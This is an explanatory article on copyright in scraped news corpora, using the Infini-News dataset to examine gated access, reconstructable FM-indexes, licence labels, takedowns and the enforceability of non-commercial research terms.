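# Copyrighted news text in research datasets: gated access, non-commercial terms and who must comply with the law

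## How a scraped news dataset is made, and where copyright applies

A news corpus is a large collection of news articles in a form that computers can analyse. Political scientists search them to see how newspapers covered an election or an epidemic, and computer scientists use them to study languages or to build and test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Many of the largest are made by web scraping, in which a program visits news sites and stores copies of the pages it finds.

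Scraping does not change who owns the articles. In almost every country, copyright protects an original text as soon as someone writes it, without registration, and still applies when a publisher puts the text online for free. A dataset provider (the person or organization that compiles a corpus and offers it to others) therefore distributes text that belongs to hundreds or thousands of publishers, usually without asking them.

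Providers usually put the files behind an access request, limit use to non-commercial research, and state that each user must obey the law of their own country. It is hard to judge in general how much these measures protect anyone, or whom they protect, because copyright law applies separately to each act, such as copying a page or offering the copy to others. For a single dataset, different people may perform these acts in different countries and rely on different legal grounds.

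### Infini-News, from crawl to corpus

Infini-News is a useful example because the three researchers who made it, at the University of Graz in Austria, documented almost every step when they released it in May 2026. In the university's blog post *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, the researcher who began the project recalls spending years writing separate scrapers for individual news sites and wanting to solve the problem once for nearly every case.

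The raw material comes from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away to "researchers, companies and individuals" (Common Crawl, *Frequently asked questions*). In October 2016 it started a separate news archive, CC-News. Common Crawl's *News Dataset Available* (2016) explains that the monthly main crawl was poorly suited to news, while a dedicated crawler could release files every day. The crawler reads RSS and Atom feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's latest articles) and news sitemaps, follows the links and fetches each article. In a mailing-list message also titled *News Dataset Available*, Nagel (2016) reported over 1,000 sites and 50,000 articles a day at launch.

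The crawler uses WARC files, the standard container for web archives, to save everything a news site's server sends back, including the article, menus, advertisements, page code and technical headers. Ten years of these files came to 180 TB, which few research groups can store, let alone search.

In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) describe streaming the WARC files through trafilatura, a program that extracts each article's text, title, author and publication date from the surrounding page. They then ran three language classifiers over the text and worked out each site's country of origin from its web address, Wikidata entries and details on its pages. The remaining text takes up 3.4 TB, about a fiftieth of the original volume. It comprises 1,357,027,742 articles from 133,565 hostnames (site addresses such as bbc.co.uk), dating from August 2016 to April 2026. About 22%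 of the articles come from the United States. Extrapolating from a sample of a million articles, they estimate that the dataset contains 1.19 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which they describe as comparable to standard training datasets for such models. They kept duplicates so that users can trace how a story spread, which means a wire story that forty papers ran appears forty times.

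They also built a search index, which works as if every string running from some point in the corpus to its end had been listed in alphabetical order. All the strings that begin with a given phrase are then next to each other, so two binary searches can find the first and last of them, and their positions give the number of times the phrase occurs. Each search halves the remaining list at every step, so a list of 3.4 trillion strings takes about 42 steps. For a phrase of length *m* in a text of length *n*, the work grows as *m* log *n*. In the team's tests, the median query over the whole corpus took 6.5 milliseconds.

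Infini-News is intended mainly for academic use. Commercial archives such as Factiva and LexisNexis charge high fees, and their contracts forbid researchers from sharing articles, so it is difficult for others to check published results. Infini-News is free and larger than Factiva over the same period (1.36 billion articles against 1.12 billion). Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest using it to study how national presses framed the same crisis, or to detect identical text that appears in many outlets at once, a possible sign of a coordinated influence campaign. They also propose uses in language model research, including retrieval systems that look up articles to answer questions. One risk they acknowledge is that someone could train a language model on the corpus in violation of the publishers' terms.

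### The rights involved

Two rights matter most, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) begins with European definitions of both. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (a legal adviser) at the EU's Court of Justice, was advising on *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian web publisher is suing over news summaries by Google's Gemini chatbot. The judges have not yet ruled and need not follow his advice.

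The reproduction right is the owner's exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying. In EU law it extends to copies that are "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", and to copies of all or part of a work. A copy counts even if it exists on a server for only a few seconds and nobody looks at it. The second right, making available, is the right to control whether a work is put online where people can reach it from a place and at a time they choose. It covers offering access to the work, even if nobody uses that access. US law has no right by that name, but the exclusive rights to distribute copies and to display a work publicly cover many of the same acts.

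Both rights protect wording but not facts. Anyone may repeat that a central bank raised interest rates on a Thursday, even if they learned it from a newspaper, but the reporter's sentences about it are protected. The same distinction applies to the columns of the Infini-News files. A label recording that an article is in Greek and concerns sport is a fact about the article, while the body text column contains the publisher's expression word for word.

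Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive also gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications by online service providers. This right exists alongside the copyright that journalists acquire and usually transfer to their employers. A "press publication" is, roughly, an issue or item of a regularly updated title, made up mainly of journalism, whose publisher takes editorial responsibility for informing the public. The right does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts, benefits only publishers established in the EU, and lasts for two years from the January after publication. Infini-News spans ten years, so only the 290 million or so articles that Common Crawl has collected since January 2024, about a fifth of the corpus, are likely to be recent enough, and many of those come from publishers outside the EU. Ordinary copyright, which in the EU generally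 lasts until seventy years after the author's death, still applies to the rest.

European law permits some copying without the owner's consent, mostly through exceptions for uses that are defined in advance and subject to conditions. The exceptions relevant here cover text and data mining (TDM), which the 2019 directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. One exception is for research bodies, and a general one is open to anyone unless the rights holder has objected.

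The United States relies instead on fair use, a defence that a court assesses case by case. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where factual writing generally receives less protection than fiction;
3. the amount taken, and how important that part is, in relation to the work as a whole;
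4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

A provider who relies on fair use has to predict how a judge would weigh all the factors together, possibly years after the release. An exception applies only if the provider meets all of its conditions.

### Six acts in the life of the dataset

Two more parties are involved once a corpus is shared. The host is the platform that stores the files and serves them to the public, in this case Hugging Face, a US company whose site is a standard place to share datasets and models. A downstream user is anyone who obtains the files and analyses them or trains a model on them.

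| Act | Who performs it for Infini-News | What happens to the articles | Rights chiefly at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Common Crawl | Complete copies of pages go into an archive that anyone can download | Reproduction, making available |
| Extracting text | The Graz researchers | Each article's wording goes into a new file, without the page around it | Reproduction |
| Hosting | The Graz researchers upload; Hugging Face stores and serves | Approved outsiders can fetch the text | Reproduction, making available |
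| Downloading | The downstream user | A further copy lands on the user's machine | Reproduction |
| Training | A downstream user who builds a model | Software copies and processes the text to adjust the model | Reproduction |
| Producing output | Whoever operates the model | An answer may repeat or paraphrase an article | Reproduction, making available |

Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about whether copyright applies to crawling, the first step in making a dataset. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The letter's central accusation is that Common Crawl infringes copyright both by creating its datasets and by distributing them (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl argues that copyright governs outputs that convey a protected work to the public and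 has never governed reading. The comparison with reading fits analysis better than archiving, because Common Crawl keeps a full copy of every page it crawls and offers the copies to the public. In the EU, the reproduction right covers even temporary copies, so the argument would succeed only if an exception applied.

Extraction concentrates the protected material, because trafilatura removes mostly navigation and advertising and keeps the journalism. The more compact version of the search index, an FM-index, is a compressed form of the text. Software can rebuild the original passages from it, so building one is arguably a further act of reproduction.

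Hosting distributes the text outside the laboratory. The Graz researchers decide to publish Infini-News and write its conditions, while Hugging Face operates the servers. Common Crawl's terms also matter at this stage because Infini-News passes on text from its archive. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that users generally may not republish crawl data unless fair use allows it. Read literally, this means a provider in Austria has to rely on an American doctrine even before the publishers' own rights are considered.

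Each download is then a separate reproduction, made by the person who downloads the corpus. Its Hugging Face page showed 31,619 downloads in one month. Readers cannot tell from this figure how many people downloaded the corpus or where they were. Location matters because each country's law governs the copying done there.

Szpunar further divides training into the stages before it, the training itself and the finished model, and concludes that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. On the press publishers' right, Szpunar does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar advised the judges to leave the training questions unanswered, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's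 articles, so these views are provisional.

The distinction between facts and wording matters much more for a chatbot's output. A summary of the opinion in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), gives two considerations for deciding whether a chatbot's answer reproduces an article. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. The second is whether the answer only retells the facts or follows the article's form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. These considerations can apply even without training on the article, because a chatbot can fetch and summarise it when a user asks a question, much as the retrieval systems that Lazzaroni and colleagues propose would do with Infini-News.

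Permission for one of these acts does not cover the next. Even if Austrian law allows a university to copy articles for research, the university might not be allowed to publish the copies, and a company that downloads them might not be allowed to train a product on them.

### Four claims about the law

Infini-News's makers present its legal position in two documents, the paper (including its checklist and datasheet) and the Hugging Face dataset card, the University of Graz's *INFINI-NEWS Corpus*. Together, the documents make four claims.

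1. The articles remain the publishers' copyright. Lazzaroni and colleagues add that, as with other web-derived corpora, nobody can fully audit the status of each document. Open licences apply only to what the researchers made themselves: the MIT licence to their code, and CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial reuse with attribution, to the derived metadata. The summary table on the card gives "CC-BY-4.0" as the licence without qualification, and only the terms further down confine it to the metadata.

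2. Access is gated and for academic use only. Applicants must have an institutional affiliation and state a research purpose, and by accepting the conditions they commit themselves to academic research. The datasheet also prohibits redistribution and commercial exploitation.

3. Research exceptions in most jurisdictions cover the release. The card is the more confident of the two documents here: the researchers write that they redistribute the articles "on the legal basis of" such exceptions. In the paper they write only that the gated release is "intended to operate within" them. Neither document lists the jurisdictions or cites a statute.

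4. Downstream users are responsible for compliance. In the paper the researchers assign users the responsibility for complying with applicable copyright law, and in the checklist they call this "jurisdictional compliance". The card has no such clause, so someone who requests access after reading only the Hugging Face page would not come across it.

The sections that follow test these four claims, beginning with the gate.

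## Gated access and other ways of restricting a news dataset

Gated access requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading a dataset's files. Anyone can still read the dataset's description and often the list of files. Gating restricts who receives a copy but doesn't change its contents, so an approved researcher gets every article word for word.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

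New datasets on Hugging Face are not gated until the owner turns gating on in the settings. In November 2024, Hugging Face's guide *Gated datasets* described the process as follows.

1. The applicant logs in to a Hugging Face account, opens the dataset's page in a browser and agrees to share their username and email address with the owner.
2. The applicant answers any further questions the owner has added, using text boxes, tick boxes, dates, a list of countries or drop-down menus. One example in the guide asks for a company and a country, with a tick box for agreeing to non-commercial use only.
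3. Under automatic approval, the default, the applicant gets access immediately. Under manual approval the request waits until the owner accepts or rejects it, and a rejected applicant cannot apply again.
4. The applicant downloads the files in the browser, or with a program that supplies a personal access token, a string of characters that identifies the account.
5. The owner can download a report on all applicants, with each one's user ID, display name, email address, status and time of request.
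6. The owner can withdraw anyone's access at any time, without notice.

The guide mentions no check on whether the answers are true. An applicant can enter the name of any university, and under automatic approval nobody reads it before the download starts. Automatic approval therefore collects names but rejects no one. With manual approval, the owner can vet applicants as strictly as time allows.

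Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so each member of a research group has to apply separately. If one member downloads the dataset to a shared server, the owner's report lists only that person, however many people use the files. Withdrawing access blocks further downloads but doesn't remove copies already on a user's machine, and only the conditions the user accepted govern those copies.

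People requesting access to Infini-News are asked for an institutional affiliation and a research purpose. Lazzaroni and colleagues accept that this cannot eliminate misuse, but argue that it establishes accountability and makes unauthorised use harder. Any gate provides some accountability, because the provider can email the people who were given access if the text turns up somewhere it shouldn't. Whether the gate makes misuse harder depends on whether anyone reads the applications, which the researchers do not specify in the paper or on the dataset card.

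Some gates work mainly as a warning. Misinfo-general, the dataset accompanying *Yesterday's News* (2024), a benchmark study of misinformation detectors, contains English-language articles from reliable and unreliable publishers. Applicants must share their contact details and accept the licence, but the makers promise not to process those details. The access page warns that many of the articles contain misinformation, hate speech or pseudo-science, and strongly urges users not to train publicly accessible language models on them. This is worded as a request, and its stated aim is to limit the harm such language does. It would do little to reassure a publisher worried about copyright, because the same reasoning would not apply to a corpus of reputable newspapers, where the copyright problem is just as large.

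There is little evidence on how providers run their gates. The closest is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI models, not datasets, on Hugging Face. Its annotators recorded whether each model had a gate and whether access required more than a username and email address. Nobody seems to have measured how many applicants dataset owners reject, how many users they later cut off, or how often a stated purpose matched the actual use. Even the owners' access reports can't be used to separate the first two figures, because they list both groups as "rejected".

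### What 31,619 downloads means

The monthly count on the Infini-News page is close to the figure in the blog post, where the University of Graz researcher mentions about 30,000 "despite virtually no publicity". Neither figure is the number of researchers who passed the gate.

According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the company counts all requests from one IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, within five minutes as a single download. Someone who fetches 500 files in four minutes therefore counts once, and someone who makes requests steadily for an hour counts about twelve times. The count also includes HEAD requests, which retrieve details of a file, such as its size, without downloading it.

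This method produces high counts for a large corpus. The Infini-News files come to about 1.7 TB in 48,978 pieces. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a full download takes about 38 hours, or roughly 450 five-minute windows, so 70 complete copies would account for the whole month's count, as would four computers reading from the corpus around the clock. The method can also undercount, since several researchers who share a university's IP address can count as one.

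Hugging Face says in *Publisher Analytics* that its download figures can count the same user more than once. Organisations that need unique counts can pay for logs of individual requests, but these logs are anonymised. A dataset's owner can therefore see who has approval and how many requests arrived, but cannot easily tell which approved users made them. The public sees only the download count.

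### An open index beside a gated corpus

The Graz researchers gate the articles but not the search index, an FM-index. On the dataset card, the University of Graz describes the index as the open way to query the corpus and states that the bulk text is available only through the gated files. Anyone can query the index online or download it and run it locally, so how much the gate restricts access depends on whether the index contains the articles.

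The word "index" suggests the back of a book, where page numbers stand beside a few hundred terms and nobody could rebuild the book from them. An FM-index is a different kind of thing. At its core is the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of rearranging a text that makes it easy to compress and can be undone. Take the word "senate", with # to mark the end. List every ending of the string alphabetically, with # before the letters, and write down the character that comes before each ending:

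| Row | Ending | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | e |
| 2 | ate# | n |
| 3 | e# | t |
| 4 | enate# | s |
| 5 | nate# | e |
| 6 | senate# | # |
| 7 | te# | a |

The index stores the right-hand column, "entse#a", in compressed form. It does not need to store the endings, because sorting the right-hand column gives their first letters: #, a, e, e, n, s, t.

The program recovers the word backwards, starting at row 1, where the right-hand column gives the last letter, e. This is the first e in that column, so it belongs to the first ending that begins with e, in row 3. The character before that ending is t. The ending that begins with t is in row 7, and the character before it is a. The a leads to row 2 and n, and the n leads to row 5 and another e. This is the second e in the column, so it belongs to the second ending that begins with e, in row 4, where the character before is s.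 The s leads to row 6 and the end marker, which shows that the program has reached the start of the word. The collected letters are e, t, a, n, e, s, which is "senate" backwards.

The same procedure works on a text of any length. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built the search engine that Infini-News uses, explain in *INFINI-GRAM MINI* that the original text need not be stored because it can be reconstructed from the index. They also store a sample of positions, which lets the software start in the middle and return one article without reconstructing the rest. Their indexes are 44% of the size of the text and could shrink to 26% if slower searches were acceptable. At 44%, an index of the Infini-News text would be about 1.5 TB, slightly smaller than the compressed files behind the gate.

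Specialists treat the ability to recover the text from the index as the main attraction of the design. Navarro and Mäkinen, in the survey *Compressed Full-Text Indexes*, write that such indexes hold enough information to reproduce any part of the text, "so they replace the text". Ferragina and Venturini, in *FM-Index Version 2*, list a command that writes out a complete copy of the original file. Speed is not much of an obstacle. *Full-text index in Minute space*, a page about the first version of the software, reports that a 600 MHz PC unpacked a 67 MB file of newswire at about 0.6 microseconds per byte. At that rate the 3.4 TB of Infini-News would take a little over three weeks, though this is only a rough guide because the software and file sizes differ. The Infini-News index comes in 117 monthly pieces, so several machines could unpack it at once.

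In law, the FM-index is therefore hard to distinguish from a ZIP archive of the articles. The EU's reproduction right covers copies in any form, and the US Copyright Act counts an object as a copy if a machine can reproduce the work from it. A ZIP archive is a copy of its contents even though people need software to read it. No court appears to have ruled on an FM-index, so this conclusion rests on analogy, but the analogy has no obvious flaw.

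The best defence of the Infini-News index is its purpose, since most people will use it to count phrases rather than read articles. The index is still a copy, but its purpose matters when a court decides whether an exception or fair use excuses the copying. In 2015 a US appeals court held that Google could scan whole books to build a search engine, partly because the public saw only short snippets and Google kept the complete scans secure. The Infini-News index gives the public something closer to the complete scans than to the snippets.

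Its makers could reply that the articles were already public. Common Crawl gives the original pages away, and others have published news text without these restrictions. For example, maxidl's *FineNews-unfiltered*, a multilingual Hugging Face dataset, is labelled with an open licence that requires only attribution, and it appears to have no gate. The Infini-News gate could not have kept the articles out of circulation, but it can limit what the Graz researchers distribute. That matters because each distributor is responsible for its own acts, though an ungated index loses most of that benefit.

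### Alternatives to a gate

Other providers restrict news text in ways that change what the user receives, or who has agreed to its release.

| Arrangement | Copying it avoids | Research it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Copies reach only institutions that have signed | Work by people whose institution cannot sign or pay |
| Secure environment | No text leaves the provider's servers | Combining the articles with outside data or models; replication by other teams |
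| Search-only interface | Users see counts and extracts instead of whole articles | Anything that requires reading or classifying complete articles |
| Altered or shuffled text | No intact article circulates, though most of the wording does | Study of how an article builds its argument; tracing of reprinted passages |
| Identifiers or code | The provider distributes no article text | Exact replication, once pages disappear or change |

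Computational linguists were getting news text through signed agreements long before Hugging Face existed. The Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, supplies collections of newswire to institutions that accept its licence. Reuters released about 800,000 of its stories from 1996 and 1997 for research, and asked for one agreement from the user's organisation and another from each individual. These arrangements resemble stricter gates, but the more important difference is that the news agencies had agreed to the distribution. An approved user of Infini-News has permission from three researchers who do not own the articles. Collections that depend on the agencies' consent cover less, because they contain only the sources that agreed to take part. The Reuters stories come from one agency over one year, while Infini-News draws on 133,565 site addresses over ten years.

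Secure environments let researchers analyse text without receiving a copy of it. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries with millions of digitised volumes, lets researchers analyse copyrighted books on a virtual computer and reviews their results before release. ProQuest's TDM Studio applies a similar idea to newspapers. George Mason University's *Text & Data Mining Sources* recommends it because EBSCO, Factiva, Nexis Uni and ProQuest itself all prohibit mining through their ordinary search pages. Of all the arrangements here, this one gives publishers the most control, but it limits researchers. Kalinowski (2024), in the Stanford business school guide *News Scraping & Text Analysis*, notes that TDM Studio covers local papers somewhat less well than national ones. Some vendors also forbid users to feed library text into AI programs such as ChatGPT. Most of the Stanford library's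 resources are open only to current members of the university, so a team elsewhere needs its own subscription to check a Stanford result.

With a search-only interface, the provider keeps the full corpus and users send it queries. In *Copyrighted data*, the linguist Bednarek reviews the options for newspaper corpora and gives Sketch Engine, CQPweb and English-Corpora as examples. Media Cloud, a large archive for tracking news coverage, also keeps article bodies out of its public tools, as Klimin (2026) notes in *ReGKG-2025*. Researchers can use such tools to count how often newspapers wrote "illegal immigrant" each year, but not to find out whether the articles quoted any immigrants.

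In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article can be a partial reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The case concerned Infopaq, a Danish firm that monitored the press for clients and stored extracts of that length.

Search-only access also depends on how the provider configures the software, as Infini-News shows. Lazzaroni and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that their public interface returned pointers to articles and no raw text, so users would need approval to read anything. The University of Graz's later documentation, *Infini-News API v2*, includes an option that returns the whole article, up to about a megabyte, without going through Hugging Face. Even without that option, a user can request up to 10,000 bytes on either side of a match, which is enough to cover the corpus's median article of about 2,000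 characters. The interface may have changed after the paper came out. The dataset card describes the interface as public and usable without a key, although the blog post says that the tool for building sub-datasets worked only on the campus network until the university cleared it.

The interface is much less practical than the downloadable index for copying the whole corpus. At one article a second, copying all 1.36 billion articles would take 43 years, and when the blog post appeared, the public endpoint ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, with a hard drive attached. But anyone who wanted only a few thousand articles on one subject would have little reason to apply for gated access.

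The underlying engine is also open by default. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, its public service returns up to 10,000 characters on each side of a match, and its makers offer complete indexes of several Common Crawl releases for download. Those releases were already ungated, so this openness bypassed no access restrictions.

Some dataset makers alter the text to try to keep it useful while preventing people from reading it in place of the newspaper. The NELA-GT collections, made for research on misinformation, are the best-known example in news, and they replace short runs of words with symbols. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2021) released nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 sources in *NELA-GT-2020*, with reliability ratings for the sources, and *NELA-GT-2022* (2022) added 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets. The NOW corpus of English-language web news, whose bulk text Klimin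 found on sale from US$395, omits ten words in every 200. The Leipzig Corpora Collection breaks texts into sentences and puts them in random order.

Bednarek notes that researchers can still count word frequencies in corpora of this kind, but that the study of discourse, or how the parts of a text connect, is limited. A detector that learns from vocabulary and style can still work on text with gaps. But a search for identical passages in different newspapers, one of the main proposed uses of Infini-News, would stop at every gap, and in a shuffled corpus it could match single sentences at most.

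Altering the text gives less legal protection than it appears to. Removing ten words in 200 leaves 95% of the wording, and an English article of 2,000 characters would lose fewer than twenty words. After the Infopaq ruling, a single sentence in a shuffled corpus may still be a partial copy. Alteration does protect the publisher's market, because few people would read an article with missing words, or a set of unconnected sentences, instead of the original. That helps under the fourth fair use factor, but the corpus is still subject to copyright.

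The remaining option is to share no text. Bednarek suggests that researchers publish their search terms, newspapers, dates and method of handling duplicates, so that others could in theory rebuild the corpus, or release derived data such as word-frequency lists. Lazzaroni and colleagues propose sharing lists of article identifiers, which they say avoids the licensing problems of sharing data. Some owners already require this. Factiverse, which publishes data for fact-checking, states on one of its gated pages that users may share the document identifiers of a health misinformation collection but not the documents.

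GDELT, a database that monitors the world's news, lost about two and a half weeks of records during an outage in June and July 2025. Klimin rebuilt a sample of 281,620 records from web archives and published each article's themes, people, places and tone, along with the location of the archived page. The release leaves out the articles, though Klimin warns that the quotation fields can contain passages from them. Anyone who wants the text can fetch it from the archive, so each user does the copying instead of the provider.

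Rebuilding a corpus in this way is unreliable. Klimin aimed for 594,348 articles but ended with fewer than half, because the archives lacked pages, downloads failed or the dates turned out to be wrong. Sharing the code does not guarantee the same result either. Lazzaroni and colleagues compared Infini-News with Fundus, a news scraper with hand-written rules for 172 publishers. Both read the same archive files, and the comparison covered the same publishers and 48 hours, but Infini-News typically returned about 30% more articles for a given search term.

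Identifiers also work only as long as someone else keeps the text. Those in Infini-News point either to the gated corpus or to the Common Crawl archive. In June 2026, American publishers asked Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete what it holds. If it complied, the identifiers that point to it would stop working, and only researchers who had already downloaded the full text could check each other's work.

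## What "non-commercial research only" can bind

Infini-News limits its text to academic use, but the researchers who set this condition own none of the articles. People who do not own a work cannot license others to copy it, so any conditions they attach to such a licence have no force under copyright law. Whether the restriction binds anyone therefore depends on what else the researchers own and what users have promised them.

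### Four layers in one download

A licence for a news dataset might cover up to four layers, which can belong to different people.

| Layer | What it is in Infini-News | Who could license it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Text and headlines | The publishers, or the agencies and writers who supplied them |
| Added metadata | Language labels, country of origin | The researchers, if the labels qualify for protection |
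| Packaging | Choice and arrangement of the records | The researchers, if the arrangement is original |
| Database right | Investment in collecting and checking the contents | Whoever made the investment, if based in the EU |

How much a provider owns depends on how much it has added. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit by lawyers and computer scientists, write that dataset creators can hold copyright in new content such as annotations. Their example is SQuAD, a reading test for language models, whose makers paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Infini-News adds much less original material. Its language labels are unlikely to qualify for copyright, because software produced them and they only record facts. The way it organizes the articles is unlikely to qualify either. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused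 copyright to an alphabetical telephone directory, however much work had gone into it, and taking every article Common Crawl collected and sorting them by month requires similarly little creativity.

The database right comes from a 1996 EU directive and does not require originality. It belongs to the maker who invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. For fifteen years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database, even if they never agreed to any terms. The right does not affect copyright in the contents, and US law has no equivalent. A university in Austria can hold the EU right, but a US body such as Common Crawl cannot.

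The database right is therefore what could best help the Graz researchers stop a third party in the EU from copying the whole corpus. Lazzaroni and colleagues do not mention it in their paper, and they might struggle to enforce it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that only investment in gathering and checking existing material counts, and Common Crawl did most of the gathering. In 2021 the court added that the extraction must threaten the maker's chance of recovering its investment, which is difficult to show for a corpus that is given away free.

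The Infini-News terms are therefore stricter for the articles, which the researchers don't own, than for the metadata, which they may own. The articles are limited to academic use, while the CC BY 4.0 licence lets companies use the metadata.

### How providers label other people's text

HPLT (2023), a European project that compiles text in many languages from web crawls, separates rights in the text from rights in the dataset more clearly. Its makers state in their licence that they own none of the text. They apply CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up rights, only to the "actual packaging". CC0 also covers the database right, so HPLT cannot legally restrict commercial use. If copyright owners send a complaint identifying their work, HPLT promises to remove the affected sources from the next release, but this does not remove them from copies people have already saved.

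Some providers decline to choose a licence. In *Dataset License?* on Hugging Face, binga asked the McAuley Lab, a university research group, which licence covered one of its datasets. The lab replied that it was "not in a position to assign a license" and had released the data mainly for research. This is a fair account of what a compiler can grant, but it leaves the user without permission from anyone.

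Others choose a licence they have no authority to grant. Stefan171 published *TheGuardian.com Website Articles*, 138,235 rows scraped from the newspaper's site, under Apache 2.0, a software licence that allows commercial use. Apache 2.0 defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, and nothing on the dataset card suggests that the uploader was either. The same card lists uses that the Guardian does not permit, including machine learning and anything commercial. Someone filtering Hugging Face by licence would see only the Apache label.

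That dataset is no longer available. According to a notice on a later copy of Stefan171's card, access ended after a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright owners ask hosts to remove material. Access to NLP-RISE's *The Guardian Climate News Corpus*, which a climate research benchmark uses, ended the same way. Neither a permissive label nor a research purpose prevented removal. After a similar complaint from The New York Times, magdalnk of Hugging Face told an uploader in *Legal issue(s)* that the company must remove access when it receives a takedown notice, although the uploader can contest it.

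Phare, a chatbot safety test from the company Giskard, mixes material with different copyright owners within a single record. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) scraped Wikipedia, satirical sites and newspapers including The New York Times, Le Monde and El País, then generated questions about the facts in those pages and reviewed the results by hand. Giskard releases the dataset under CC BY 4.0, which suits questions about reported facts because such questions need not repeat the reporter's sentences. But the licence covers only rights that the licensor has authority to license, so any article excerpt in the dataset still belongs to the newspaper.

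### When the publisher takes part

Research on news recommendation, in which software predicts which articles a reader will click, relies more often on datasets from companies in the news business. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Microsoft's MIND dataset appeared in 98 of them, the Norwegian Adressa in 31 and the Danish EB-NeRD in nine.

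MIND comes from MSN News, which republishes other publishers' stories. Microsoft offers it for research only and warns users that others may own the rights in the documents. The public version includes headlines, abstracts and click records but not the article text. Researchers who want the text have to scrape it from the original URLs, some of which no longer work (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024, *EB-NeRD*). Microsoft's terms can therefore restrict use of the click records, which it collected itself, but researchers make their own copies of the articles.

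Adressa and EB-NeRD were released with the publishers' agreement. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) released Adressa together with the Trondheim newspaper that supplied the articles, and limits it to non-commercial use. Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, released EB-NeRD with the full text of 125,541 articles and the reading records of about 1.1 million users. The dataset includes a field that marks which articles are behind the newspaper's paywall.

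A publisher that restricts its own articles can enforce the restriction as their copyright owner, even against someone who got the files from a third party. Ekstra Bladet could do this for all its text except what it had bought in, such as agency stories. A restriction on EB-NeRD therefore has much more force than the same words on Infini-News. As with the Reuters stories, relying on the publisher's consent narrows coverage, here to a single newspaper.

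### Conditions and promises

Copyright owners can permit copying on condition that it stays non-commercial. Anyone who breaks the condition is copying without permission, whether or not they agreed to the terms. A US appeals court applied this reasoning to a free software licence in 2008. Creative Commons licences work in a similar way, because the owner's offer extends to everyone who receives the work, even if they get it from someone else. The condition matters only to people who need permission, and the Creative Commons licences expressly do not apply where a copyright exception allows the use.

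A contract can restrict the use of material that the provider doesn't own, because the user agrees to the limits in return for the file. It normally binds only those who agree to it. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and a price-comparison site, the Court of Justice held that EU database law does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract.

A 1996 US case shows whom such a promise binds. ProCD had compiled a national phone directory from more than 3,000 local ones and sold consumers a cheap version for non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought it and sold access to the listings online. The appeals court held him to the terms, even assuming that copyright did not protect the listings. It added that someone who found a copy in the street would not be bound by them.

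The academic-only condition on the text of Infini-News is mostly a promise of this kind, made by the account holder who accepts the conditions on Hugging Face. A colleague who copies the files from a shared server has not accepted them, and the account holder's employer is a party only if the account holder had authority to act for it. Microsoft tries to address this in its research licence by treating any use of the materials as acceptance. US courts are more willing to enforce terms that a user clicked to accept than terms the user may never have seen.

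If an approved user broke the promise to use the corpus only for non-commercial research, the Graz researchers or their university could sue, depending on who made the agreement. The publishers could not normally sue for breach, because they are not parties to the agreement. Contract damages usually compensate the claimant's own loss, and it is hard to see what a university loses when a company trains a product on a free corpus. The publishers may well lose something, but they would have to sue for copyright infringement, which they could do even without the non-commercial terms.

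If an approved user posts the files on another site and a company downloads them, the user has broken the ban on redistribution, but the company never agreed to the dataset's terms. A company that rebuilt the articles from the ungated search index would be in much the same position, because it would not have agreed to the terms either. In both cases the publishers' copyright still applies to the company's copies, but the researchers could act against the company only if they held an enforceable database right.

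Some US courts might not enforce the promise even against someone who made it. Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use, but songwriters and music publishers owned the lyrics. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against Genius because its complaint was in substance about copying, and federal copyright law leaves such claims to the copyright owner. A provider that sued over copied news articles would face the same objection. In the EU, the 2019 directive makes contract terms unenforceable where they contradict the exception for research bodies, but it doesn't give the same protection to companies that rely on the general TDM exception.

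### Three tests of "non-commercial"

Creative Commons defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The definition concerns the use, so a company can make non-commercial use of a work and a charity can make commercial use of one. Microsoft's research licence is stricter and allows only "non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". The Infini-News conditions also require academic research and an institutional affiliation.

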